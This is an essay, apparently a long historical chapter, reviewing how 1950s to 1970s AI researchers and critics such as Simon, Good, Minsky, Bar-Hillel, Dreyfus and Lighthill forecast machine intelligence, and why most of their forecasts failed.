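4. People would educate this machine, by demonstration and reward at first and later by talking to it, and would teach it how it was built.
5. They would then ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. At that stage there would be an explosive development in science, by which Good meant one far faster than any science had ever seen.

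Good's date depended on the first step. He thought the second and third would mostly take money, and his cost estimate covers those two. He started from the roughly 10 billion neurons in the human cerebral cortex, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches that receive signals. He does not show how he reached $500 million, but it works out to five cents per neuron. He thought this might be too much, because electronic components would work about a million times as fast as a neuron. These figures give some idea of what a large artificial brain might cost, but they can't be used to predict when anyone would know how to build even a small one.

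Educating the machine could also have taken a long time. A child needs about twenty years of education before designing computers, but Good allowed sixteen for the whole programme. He presumably expected a fast machine to learn quickly, though he doesn't say so.

He gives no timetable for the lizard, which nobody had built in 1962. He points out that it is "totally unable to play draughts", something programs could already do. He had noticed that the field's best-known successes were not on the route he was proposing, which also made them poor evidence of progress along it. If time spent in evolution measures difficulty, building the lizard is nearly all of the work.

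Good's confidence seems to have come from faster programming. People could now change a program in minutes instead of weeks, so he expected work on AI to expand exponentially for about eight years. Faster programming was a reason to expect more experiments, but not a basis for estimating how many it would take to build a machine with a lizard's intelligence. He also suspected that better programs might not be enough, and that the machine might need random-looking networks, partly modelled on the brain, with many parts working at once.

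Good raised other doubts in the essay, some of them in the notes. A brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, which would undermine the second step. R. A. Fairthorne had warned him that experiments on small artificial networks could be very misleading about large ones. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling, though Good thought it "odds on" that it did not. If it did, he wrote, machines would still translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. The hope of an explosion would then rest on specially bred human geniuses.

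### The intelligence explosion

The 1965 paper made a shorter version of the argument famous. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough.

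Good had held some form of this view for years. A note to the 1962 essay traces the idea of an explosive development to a remark he published in 1951. In Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, he wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He thought the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

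By definition, the machine would be a better designer than any person, but this does not guarantee an explosion, because each new design may also be harder than the last. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design its successor and each generation works twice as fast as the one before. If each design takes one and a half times as much work as the previous one, the next generations take nine months, then about seven, and even an endless series would fit into four years. If each design takes three times as much work, the next generations take 18 months, then 27, and progress slows down. Good's argument does not show which case is closer to the truth.

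It also gives no date, since it starts with a machine that nobody had built. According to the paper's abstract, designing that machine required a better understanding of the human brain, or of human thought, or both. Much of the paper is therefore about how the brain might store memories and meanings. Good adapted Hebb's theory of the brain, which Rochester had worked on simulating. So the gap that Good filled with a lizard in 1962 remained in 1965, and "more probable than not" was his judgement of how soon somebody would fill it.

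### The Air Force's 1980

Good spoke only for himself, but groups of experts also made estimates. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider argues for close partnerships between people and computers. He reports that a study group looking at the Air Force's future research expected it to be 1980 before machines alone could do "much thinking or problem solving of military significance".

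This prediction is much weaker than Simon's forecast of the same year, which also pointed to 1980, because a machine could do a good deal of militarily useful problem solving without being able to do most of what a person can. The group also seems to have meant 1980 as the earliest likely date. Licklider doesn't say how they arrived at the date.

He used the estimate to work out how long his partnerships would be useful. Five years to develop them would leave fifteen to use them before machines could manage alone, but he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500", with the same upper figure as McCarthy's later "five to 500 years". Counting from 1965, the period would end between 1975 and 2465. He did not need a precise figure, because he thought the partnership would be worth having in either case. He wrote that he conceded the distant future to machines partly to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts.

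### RAND asks about an IQ of 150

RAND, where Newell and Shaw had worked on the Logic Theorist, took a more systematic approach. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and the reasons of some who disagree, and then answer again. The method is meant to provide the benefit of a discussion without letting a good speaker or a famous member sway the group.

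They approached about 150 people. Of the 82 who answered at least one questionnaire, just over half were RAND staff or consultants. The respondents formed six panels, each covering one subject, such as automation, space or the prevention of war. The panels answered four rounds of questionnaires about two months apart, and each panel returned 14 or 15 a round on average. For most developments, respondents' answers were used to find the year by which each of them thought the chance would reach 50%. The study reports the median of those years and the quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers.

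For one item, the automation panel estimated when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth. Opinion was so divided that the upper quartile was "never". Gordon and Helmer then changed the item to a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests" and scores above 150. In the next round the median was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the last round they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

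Gordon and Helmer offer this as an example of how clearer wording can bring experts closer to agreement. The experts did move closer, but the new question was also much easier. A machine could score 150 on a written test and still be unable to run an office or plan an experiment, so the 1990 date is not a forecast of human-level machine intelligence. Those who had answered "never" may not have changed their minds about the original question.

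The quartiles show how much the panel members disagreed, not how unsure each of them was. Gordon and Helmer also asked some panels, including this one, for the year by which they were 90% confident an event would happen. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year. If the IQ item followed that pattern, a 50% chance by 1990 would imply a 90% chance by about 2011, two decades later.

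The median was almost certainly wrong even for the easier target. In 1997, David Stork still judged that computers fell far short in understanding language, which a machine would need to read the questions. The study's summary makes the forecast harder to check by predicting "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* uses this phrase as an example of a prediction too vague to judge, and asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Such a machine would count under the wording the panel saw.

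Gordon and Helmer warned readers not to trust their results too much. The panels were small and their membership changed, people answered questions outside their expertise, and perhaps a majority of the questions were ambiguous. The study also did badly on world population, a subject with far better data than AI. It suggested about 8 billion people by 2100, and Bauman's RAND retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, puts the error at about 80 years.

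### Michie's poll of 1972

In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie conducted the earliest known survey to ask directly about human-level machine intelligence. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level. Michie published the results in 1973, and Firschein and colleagues presented them more readably the same year. The dates below come from their version, as given by Muehlhauser, with waiting times from 1972 added.

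| Expected wait | Date | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | By 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The famous short forecasts were therefore a minority view, at least by 1972. Only about 18 of the 67 expected success by 1992, a date later than Simon's 1980 and within Minsky's "generation". The "15 years" that Darrach said he commonly heard from researchers in 1970 looks unrepresentative too. But the poll took place five years after Simon's chess deadline, and some respondents may have been more hopeful in 1960, when no poll recorded their views.

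About 59% of Michie's respondents, the first two groups combined, expected adult human-level systems by 2022, so the poll does not show a cautious majority either. If the answers in the middle group were spread evenly over its thirty years, the median date would be about 2014. No system had reached that level by the end of 2022, so most of the respondents were too optimistic, including many who disagreed with Simon and Minsky, whose public predictions had failed earlier.

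The remaining 42% of respondents were right that human-level machine intelligence would take more than fifty years. Their answer covers predictions as different as 2030 and 2500 and includes no reasons, so it is hard to know how much credit they deserve.

The 59% is also not a probability, because Michie does not seem to have asked people how confident they were, as Muehlhauser points out. Someone who chose "20 to 50 years" may have been nearly certain or thought it only slightly more likely than the alternatives. Good had given probabilities, but they were only his own. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005, so for 33 years nobody seems to have checked whether opinion across the field was changing.

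## The contemporaries who doubted the forecasts

Michie's poll showed how many computer scientists expected a long wait, but not why. Other doubters had published their reasons years earlier, while the founders were still making their forecasts. Some identified quite precisely what the programs of the day lacked, but were less accurate about what no computer would ever do.

### The box in the pen

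One of the earliest detailed doubts concerned translation. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the goal in his title "just a dream" for the foreseeable future. Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, had surveyed the research groups working on machine translation. He built his case on the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a short story in which little John looks for his toy box and is very happy to find it.

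1. "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and most languages have a different word for each.
2. Grammar and a dictionary allow both meanings.
3. A reader picks the enclosure at once, from knowing the usual sizes of things. A toy box fits in a playpen and not in a writing pen.
4. Translation programs had no such knowledge. A programmer could add a special rule for this sentence, but it would fail on the next one.

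Many researchers hoped that the surrounding words would settle the meaning of an ambiguous word. Warren Weaver, an officer of the Rockefeller Foundation, had suggested in 1949 that a word's meaning becomes clear if you look at enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already know about the world. A program that took "pen" to mean a writing instrument whenever "inkstand" appeared nearby would get "The pen was in the inkstand" right but "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

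His colleagues usually asked why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that this would take a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he thought "utterly chimerical". Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, because people know endless things they have never stored. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine, ten or eleven. A machine would have to draw such inferences too, and nobody had a serious proposal for how it could.

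Bar-Hillel also explained why researchers thought they were nearly finished. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English translations. If a program settles the sixteen easy words and leaves four with three possible translations each, only 81 combinations remain, so most of the work seems to be done even though the hard words are left. He called the belief that the last 20% of a job takes a quarter of the effort already spent the "80% fallacy". He expected the last 20% to take many times that effort, and thought a few per cent would never be achieved.

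Anthony Oettinger of Harvard agreed with the main outlines of the critique (Oettinger 1963), although he had built an early mechanical dictionary and had good reason to resist it. An official American report of 1966 was similarly gloomy about machine translation.

Bar-Hillel was right that good translation requires knowledge of the world, and for decades he was also right that nobody could supply it to a machine. Today's language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and much machine translation, acquire this knowledge in a way he did not consider, without anyone entering the sizes of pens and boxes. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers in the network until it predicts the words of an enormous amount of text well, which requires learning a good deal about which things fit inside which. The network represents "pen" by a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding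 words, so the representation differs between a story about a toy box and one about an inkstand.

Given the whole story, the leading models of 2026 can normally choose the playpen and explain the choice by the sizes of the objects. A program that translates one sentence at a time has less context and may still choose the writing pen. The sentence has become a poor test because people have discussed it in print for over sixty years, and the models have probably trained on the answer. New sentences of the same kind are a better test, and the models handle most of them too.

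So Weaver was half right, because the neighbouring words are not enough by themselves, but a machine can learn much of the missing knowledge from other text. Bar-Hillel had little faith in such methods. His survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), has a section criticising "the Overestimation of Statistics". Two years later Bar-Hillel (1962) went further, writing that fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". That claim is very hard to defend now. His practical advice, to have a person correct the machine's output, has lasted better, and people still follow it when mistakes would be serious.

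### Shannon and Pierce

Claude Shannon had signed the Dartmouth application, so he was not hostile to the field. In a 1961 panel discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, he described a friend's chart ranking computer scientists by how closely they thought computers resembled brains. The friend had placed Shannon "a little left of center", slightly towards those who saw a close resemblance.

Shannon accepted that a computer could in principle imitate a brain, since it can imitate any machine that someone can describe exactly. But the imitation would usually be much slower than the brain, and nobody could describe a brain in nearly enough detail. He also thought brains and the computers of his day worked very differently. A single wrong connection generally causes errors in a computer, while a brain keeps working with many faulty parts. The computers did one small operation at a time, while a brain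 does many at once.

He suggested that engineers might need "a different type of computer" for pattern recognition and translation. No single component would have an easily described job, and only groups of components would do something recognisable. He warned that such a machine might be very difficult to invent.

In 1963 he expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years, but no spectacular results from simulated nerve nets without a breakthrough in understanding the brain. The simulated nets had at most a few thousand neurons, while he estimated that the brain had ten billion. He thought the problem of smarter-than-human machines that might take over lay "a long way in the future" and might never arise.

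Shannon's forecast about nerve nets held for the twenty years it covered. His description of an imagined computer also fits a modern neural network well, since it is usually hard to say what any single number in the network does. He seems to have expected new hardware, though, and today's networks run as programs on digital chips. Those chips do many operations at once, which is a little closer to what he had in mind. "A long way in the future" is too vague to score precisely, but it was still a better guide than Simon's forecast of twenty years. Muehlhauser judges that Shannon had a greater reputation at the time than Simon or Minsky.

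John Pierce, Shannon's colleague at Bell Laboratories, opened his lecture by saying that he was not an expert on computers. In the discussion, McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because he was judging by the machines and methods of the day, some of them already obsolete. Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted".

When Minsky offered his bets about what an IBM 704 might eventually read, Pierce called them nice bets and asked whether he would live long enough to see them settled. He said people liked to talk about things in the future that nobody could prove would not happen, and he called this "good clean fun". His objection required no knowledge of programming, because an undated claim is easy to make and gives a listener little idea of what to expect. He ended by quoting the head of NASA, who had said on television that the agency had a step-by-step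 programme "in which each step is based on the next".

McCarthy was right that computers would change beyond recognition, but he did not say how long the changes would take to matter. Pierce said he did not know what would happen, so he left no forecast of his own to score.

### Dreyfus's argument

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, was the most thorough critic. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired him through his brother Stuart, who worked there, to evaluate its AI research. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to the alchemists, whose early success in distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt encouraged them to spend centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

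1. Work on AI begins with quick success on easy tasks and then stalls.
2. Where it stalls, people rely on abilities that the programs lack.
3. Researchers expect to get past the difficulty because they assume that all thinking consists of separate, definite steps like a computer's. The evidence does not support this.
4. Success on the easy tasks is therefore no sign of progress towards the hard ones, and the limit of what digital computers can do may be near.

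Dreyfus had plenty of evidence that progress had stalled. The chess program of Newell, Shaw and Simon had not improved in five years. In 1962 Newell had listed problems in organising such programs and admitted that most were still unsolved. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who built the geometry program at IBM, had written that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but no machine was doing so by then. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, and had mainly learned how complicated language is. Even Bar-Hillel had been too hopeful about machines that read print. In 1959 he passed on an estimate that a reliable, versatile one was five years away, but in 1963 Oettinger could see none coming.

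Dreyfus also checked claims that others had repeated. The psychiatrist Ross Ashby, who had been at Dartmouth, praised Gelernter's program for a geometrical proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found the same proof credited to Pappus, around AD 300. (He was not always so careful. He accepted the story that Samuel's program had beaten a former Connecticut checkers champion.)

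He named three human abilities that the programs lacked:

- Fringe consciousness, or being guided by things one has not examined. A chess player whom Newell and Simon recorded begins, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then works through possible moves. People consider well under 100 positions before a move, so the player had probably not checked every piece and its defenders in turn. Something about the whole board drew attention to that part of it.
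- Telling the essential from the inessential. Newell, Shaw and Simon had a program that planned its proofs by ignoring small differences between expressions. But before it ran, they had sorted its twelve operations into eight essential ones and four inessential ones. Dreyfus thought they had done the part that took insight.
- Tolerating ambiguity. "Stand near me" may mean pressed up close if one says it to a child in a crowd, and a mile away if one says it to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. People make the meaning as exact as the occasion requires and leave the rest vague.

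He thought people combine all three when they recognise a face, or see that an unfamiliar painting is a Cézanne.

For the third step, Dreyfus turned to Newell and Simon's own comparison of the General Problem Solver with a person thinking aloud. They reported that the program explained the person's behaviour with five exceptions. In one, the person went back and corrected an earlier step, and nothing in the program corresponded to that. Newell and Simon treated the exceptions as details to fix later, but Dreyfus took them as evidence that people were doing something other than search. The comparison covered only one person, so it was weak evidence for either view.

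The fourth step contains what people now call the first-step fallacy, the assumption that solving a simple version of a problem is measurable progress toward solving the whole problem. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an anthology of the early papers, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus objected that by this definition even climbing a tree for the first time would count as "tangible progress" towards a moon flight, because it brings the climber closer to the moon, although no tree could ever get him there.

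The term "first-step fallacy" had reached the business press by 1982, when a Fortune article that Muehlhauser quotes said the field had often succumbed to it. When researchers tried the next step, they usually ran into the combinatorial explosion. With ten choices at each step, a twelve-step problem has a billion times as many paths as a three-step one, so solving the shorter problem is far less than a quarter of the way to solving the longer one.

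First steps can lead to the larger goal, but it is a fallacy to assume that they will. To judge whether they will, one needs to know whether the method keeps working as the problem grows. Dreyfus's evidence that it did not was the record of stalled projects, so his argument depended heavily on whether they had really stalled.

### The replies

Newell and Simon criticised the report vigorously, according to Brey. Muehlhauser finds that AI researchers hardly responded to it, and that those who did often misrepresented it. One exception is a long, furious draft by Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert, the MIT memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Papert says that Dreyfus's facts are "almost always wrong", and that his own maiden Aunt Agatha believes the same conclusions just as firmly and for more honest reasons.

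Papert insulted Dreyfus but also made some good points. He separated three claims that Dreyfus had treated as one: that computers have some limit in principle, that the field was stagnating, and that the limit was close to what programs could already do. Knowing that a limit exists is no use to a researcher who doesn't know where it is. On stagnation, he objected that Dreyfus had no measure of progress and relied mostly on early papers from anthologies. The first aviators built and flew whole aeroplanes, while the engineers of the 1960s worked on specialised problems, which an amateur might mistake for a standstill.

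Papert's best example was chess. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no program could play "even amateur chess", and in 1967 he lost to Richard Greenblatt's program at MIT. Papert enjoyed the timing, because one of Dreyfus's papers was then in press. The game was good evidence that computer chess had not stagnated, but it did not show that Dreyfus had been wrong about the programs of 1965, and it did not support Simon's prediction that a program would be world champion by November 1967.

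Papert's claim of steady progress in every area was much less convincing for language. Two years later, the box-in-the-pen problem came up again in his work with Minsky on nursery rhymes.

His most far-sighted objection was that Dreyfus had not seriously considered whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do tasks that were too hard for the "puny machines" of the first decade. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung phone from the 2010s was about 2.9 million times as fast as an IBM 704. The extra speed did not make the symbolic programs succeed, but today's neural networks would be impossible without it.

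Armstrong and colleagues largely agree with Dreyfus. They call his predictions "astoundingly prescient" for 1965 and think he was often right for the right reasons, especially about ambiguity. A reader who commented on *AI prediction case study 2*, the online version of their chapter, was less impressed. The reader argued that Dreyfus was a stopped clock who answered "never" to anything not trivially possible, and that one correct answer from such a person teaches nobody how to predict. This is a fair warning against judging forecasters by a single success, but it does not quite fit the 1965 report, in which Dreyfus expected progress on some tasks and not on others, and explained why.

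### What digital computers can do

Dreyfus's criticism of symbolic AI is separate from his conclusion about digital computers. In his report, he divided intelligent activity into four kinds and made a forecast for each.

| Kind of activity | Dreyfus's examples | His forecast | Machines in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rote association | Learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Programmable | Easily done |
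| Simple formal systems | Checkers, noughts and crosses, reading a typed page | Further progress | Done very well |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, go, complex planning | Programmable only to a small extent | Far better than any person at chess and go |
| Everyday activity without fixed rules | Understanding language, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | "Totally intractable" | Often done well, with some odd mistakes |

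Programs can now play chess and go well and use everyday language, contrary to his claim of a permanent limit. His arguments for that limit are still useful because they show what he assumed about programs.

Dreyfus used the example of betting on horses. A horse's age and past results usually matter most, but occasionally the decisive fact is that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Dreyfus argued that a machine that checked every fact that might matter would never finish, and that one that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. But people miss decisive facts too. Papert called Dreyfus's sort of reasoning the "superhuman human fallacy" because it compares the machine with a person who overlooks nothing. A neural network also does not need to check facts one by one.

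Another argument was that each word's meaning depends on the words around it, whose meanings depend on it in turn, so a computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any. However, values that depend on each other can sometimes be found together. If two numbers add up to 10 and differ by 2, neither equation alone gives either number, but together they give 6 and 4. Language models do something loosely similar, adjusting their representations of all the words together over many rounds of calculation.

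Neural networks may not count against Dreyfus, because, as Muehlhauser points out, he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed by symbolic methods. In a later essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus described the simulation of neurons as a rival school of AI that relied on learning and statistics, whereas the symbolic school relied on problem solving and logic.

The 1965 text does not really support the defence. Dreyfus agreed that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain, but he dismissed the idea in practice because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. So he knew the difference between a digital machine and a symbolic method, and he still concluded that intelligent machines would have to be "non-digital automata". He did not foresee that researchers could ignore the brain's chemistry, borrow only the rough idea of many simple connected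 units, and use training to set the connections.

AI systems in 2026 still make common-sense mistakes that few people would make, and critics dispute whether they understand anything. But Dreyfus said at the start that he was asking what behaviour a digital computer could show. On that question, he was right to criticise the methods but reached the wrong conclusion about the machines.

### Could an outsider have known?

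Muehlhauser tried to estimate how he would have judged the forecasts at the time. He thinks he might well have believed them if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky. If he had spent more than 40 hours on it with a serious aim, such as advising a major funder, he thinks his view would probably have been closer to Shannon's and Pierce's, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus.

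If he is right, anyone willing to spend a working week on it could have seen the error. But he admits that he cannot know how the report would have read to someone who did not know what happened over the next fifty years. He might have failed to follow it, or assumed that the experts had some technical answer, or never opened a critique of computer science by a philosopher. The 15 and 40 hours are guesses about his own mind, and he made them after learning which side was right.

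Some sceptics in the 1960s made weak arguments. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, published a book against AI in 1961 that Muehlhauser stopped reading after four chapters. Taube argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove, rules out machine intelligence, but he never explained why it would not also rule out intelligent brains. He thought translation needed intuition, which is close to Bar-Hillel's point, but gave little reason why a machine could not have it. He also seemed to argue that machines cannot learn, though he admitted that some programs had learned to play checkers. Taube doubted the forecasts as firmly as Dreyfus did, so readers had to judge the sceptics' arguments rather than trust whoever was most doubtful.

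Armstrong and colleagues think it was reasonable in 1965 to find Dreyfus implausible, because he was an outsider contradicting the experts with little more than his own judgement to back him. But they think the computer scientists should have admitted that he might be partly right, and watched whether the cycle of success, excitement and difficulty continued. Dreyfus himself hoped that researchers would meet in November 1967, when Simon's ten-year predictions fell due, "to measure their vision against reality".

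## What the forecasts had in common and why they failed

The table compares the main forecasts. It omits the three-to-eight-year timetable that *Life* attributed to Minsky, because he denied it.

| Who and when | Target | Deadline | Grounds | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth applicants, 1955 | A significant advance on at least one of several problems | Summer 1956 | A conjecture that people can describe intelligence exactly | "We think" | Hard to score, because the group never worked together as planned |
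| Simon and Newell, 1957 | World chess champion | 1967 | A few working programs and the pace of research | "Will" | Met in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | An important new theorem | 1967 | The same | "Will" | No known case by 1967 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Music that critics value | 1967 | The same | "Will" | No good evidence of success by 1967 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most theories in psychology take the form of programs | 1967 | The same | "Will" | Not met |
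| Simon, 1960 | Any work a man can do | 1980 | Arguments earlier in his book | "Will" | Not met |
| Good, 1959 to 1970 | From a useful artificial brain to an ultraintelligent machine | Central dates from 1978 to 1994 | Size and cost of a brain, faster programming | Ranges and odds | Not met |
| Gordon and Helmer's panel, 1964 | Over 150 on an IQ test | 1990 | The panel's judgement | 50% | Almost certainly not met |
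| Minsky, 1967 | AI problem "substantially solved" | About 1997 | Programs that played games and handled some mathematics and English | "Convinced" | Not met |
| Michie's poll, 1972 | Adult human level | 2022, for 59% of respondents | None recorded | None recorded | Not met |

Simon, Newell and Minsky generalized from a few working programs to machines as a whole. They also knew one another and cited much the same programs, so their mistakes were not independent. Good based his forecast mainly on the brain, but he estimated the cost of enlarging an artificial brain that nobody yet knew how to build.

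None of the forecasters had measured the rate of progress. To extrapolate, a forecaster needs at least two measurements on one scale and some idea of how far along that scale the goal lies. Simon mentioned the pace of research without putting a number on it. Minsky came closest in 1961, when he claimed a tenfold improvement on the IBM 704, but he did not explain how he measured it.

Most of the targets also lacked an agreed test. Chess had one, so nearly everyone can agree that a computer met that target in 1997, when it beat the world champion, but people still argue about the targets for music and mathematical theorems.

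The forecasters differed most in how they expressed doubt. Simon wrote "will" without qualification, while Good gave ranges and odds. Good's forecasts were therefore easier to judge, but they were no more accurate, since even the latest dates in his ranges were too early.

### What had stalled by 1973

Two official inquiries show where the programs had stalled. The American one examined machine translation, which the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency had supported for about a decade. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which ran the inquiry. Its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, concluded that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text without human help and that none was "in immediate prospect". In 1962, after eight years of work, a team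 at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its machine translation. The corrected version took slightly longer than an ordinary human translation and cost more.

The committee also cited a study of people reading Russian physics papers in English. With uncorrected machine translations, they were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than with human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

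ALPAC printed sentences from a 1954 machine translation demonstration alongside the recent output of four programs, and the older sentences are easier to read. "Gasoline is prepared by chemical methods from crude oil" is good English. Ten years later, one program turned the guinea pigs in an article on space biology into "maritime piglets", and another turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". The programs had not necessarily got worse, because the demonstration had used simple or specially selected sentences. ALPAC called such results "deceptively encouraging". Treating them as evidence of progress toward general translation was an example of the first-step fallacy.

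In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and several replies. Lighthill approved of work on practical automation and on computer models of the nervous system. He was much harsher about the research meant to connect the two, which he called "Building Robots". This category included programs that solved puzzles on an imaginary table top.

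Lighthill found that even printed letters had been surprisingly difficult for machines to recognise, and that handwriting seemed "completely out of reach". He thought the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wasted. The best chess programs played at the level of county club players. Programs did well when programmers had given them a great deal of knowledge about one subject, as with DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements. A general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever".

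Most of the researchers James Lighthill consulted for his 1973 report on AI admitted to disappointment, but bold forecasts continued. In 1972, scientists he respected wrote to him that an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a person was possible in the 1980s, and that machines more intelligent than people were possible by 2000.

John McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main scientific work, the study of how to represent information and solve problems regardless of the application. But he himself called AI research "only moderately successful" so far.

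McCarthy also traced some of the dated predictions to general problem-solving schemes. Every so often, someone would propose one that could supposedly handle any problem once the machine had the relevant knowledge. He named the General Problem Solver and PLANNER, a later language for writing problem-solving programs, as two whose supporters had published such predictions. If they had been right about the schemes, the machines might have arrived on time. So these forecasts depended on an unproven theory of intelligence, although the forecasters did not present them as conditional.

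### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out one general cause of the disappointments, a failure to recognise what the combinatorial explosion implied. Chess shows the scale of the problem. In *An Example of Human Chess Play in the Light of Chess Playing Programs*, Newell and Simon (1964) assumed about 30 possible moves in each position and a game of 80 half-moves (turns by one player). That makes 30⁸⁰, or roughly 10¹¹⁸, lines of play. A computer that examined a billion billion lines every second would need about 10¹⁰⁰ seconds to finish, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

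Programmers therefore had to cut the search short. A program of 1957 examined every possibility for four half-moves, about 800,000 positions, and then estimated who was ahead. If a heuristic, or rule of thumb, reduces the 30 possible moves at each turn to the five most promising, a program can look more than eight half-moves ahead by examining the same number of positions. That is a big improvement for a chess player, but searching 80 half-moves ahead would still produce about 10⁵⁶ lines of play. Newell and Simon wrote that heuristics did not eliminate the exponential growth and could "only serve to control it".

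Heuristics sometimes reduced the search enormously. One chess program, which looked only for checkmates, first tried the moves that left the opponent the fewest replies. In one game it found a mate eight moves deep after examining 52 branches, while a full search with 30 choices at each turn would have covered more than 10²² lines. The rule works because forcing a mate means leaving the opponent almost no choice. Some tasks, such as drafting a sick-leave policy, offer no comparable sign that a person is on the right track.

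The founders knew about the combinatorial explosion from the start. The Dartmouth proposal dismissed trying every possible answer as inefficient, and McCarthy told Lighthill that by a "heuristic" researchers usually meant a way to reduce the explosion. He conceded that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems. In 1957 nobody knew how well heuristics would work on new kinds of problem, and the only way to find out was to write the programs. In their 1975 lecture, Newell and Simon said that a few runs of a theorem prover were enough to show that it had not overcome the explosion as its designers had hoped.

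Without the combinatorial explosion, a computer could have tried every possibility. It would have become chess champion well before 1967 and could have found a proof of any theorem that had one. But exhaustive search only helps when the machine can test whether an answer is correct, a condition the Dartmouth proposal had stated. No program could tell a good translation from a bad one, so even unlimited search would not have produced a translator, let alone a machine that could do any kind of work.

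### Too little computing power

By the usual figure, the IBM 704 could do roughly 12,000 floating-point additions a second. Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* estimates that a computer would need about 100 trillion instructions a second to match the human brain. On those figures, matching one brain would take about eight billion IBM 704s. Moravec's estimate is very uncertain. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, thought ten times as much computing power would more likely than not be enough, given the right software.

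Training a large language model takes even more computation. OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model that is small by today's standards, needed about 3 × 10²³ operations. An IBM 704, running 12,000 operations a second, would have taken about 800 billion years to do them.

Hans Moravec, then at Stanford, argued in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) that a lack of computing power was holding the field back. He compared human sight with the PDP-10, the computer that most American AI researchers used.

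1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends as a picture of a million points. The brain handles about ten pictures a second.
2. From the thickness of the visual part of the brain, he estimated that it applies about a thousand simple operations to each picture, such as picking out edges. That makes 10,000 whole-picture operations a second.
3. A PDP-10 took about 160 seconds to do one of them.
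4. The brain was therefore 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times as fast.

He allowed that a computer might need only a tenth of this work for vision, but still estimated that intelligent nervous systems were about a million times more powerful than computers overall. He thought this gap had distorted research by leading people to look for clever shortcuts that might not exist. He compared them to engineers trying to design an aeroplane without a strong enough engine, and wrote that "with enough power anything will fly."

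In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would necessarily produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He thought existing computers could reach it if people programmed them well enough. He pointed out that, by Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or a little under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if speed was all that was missing, he should have been able to demonstrate vision in slow motion.

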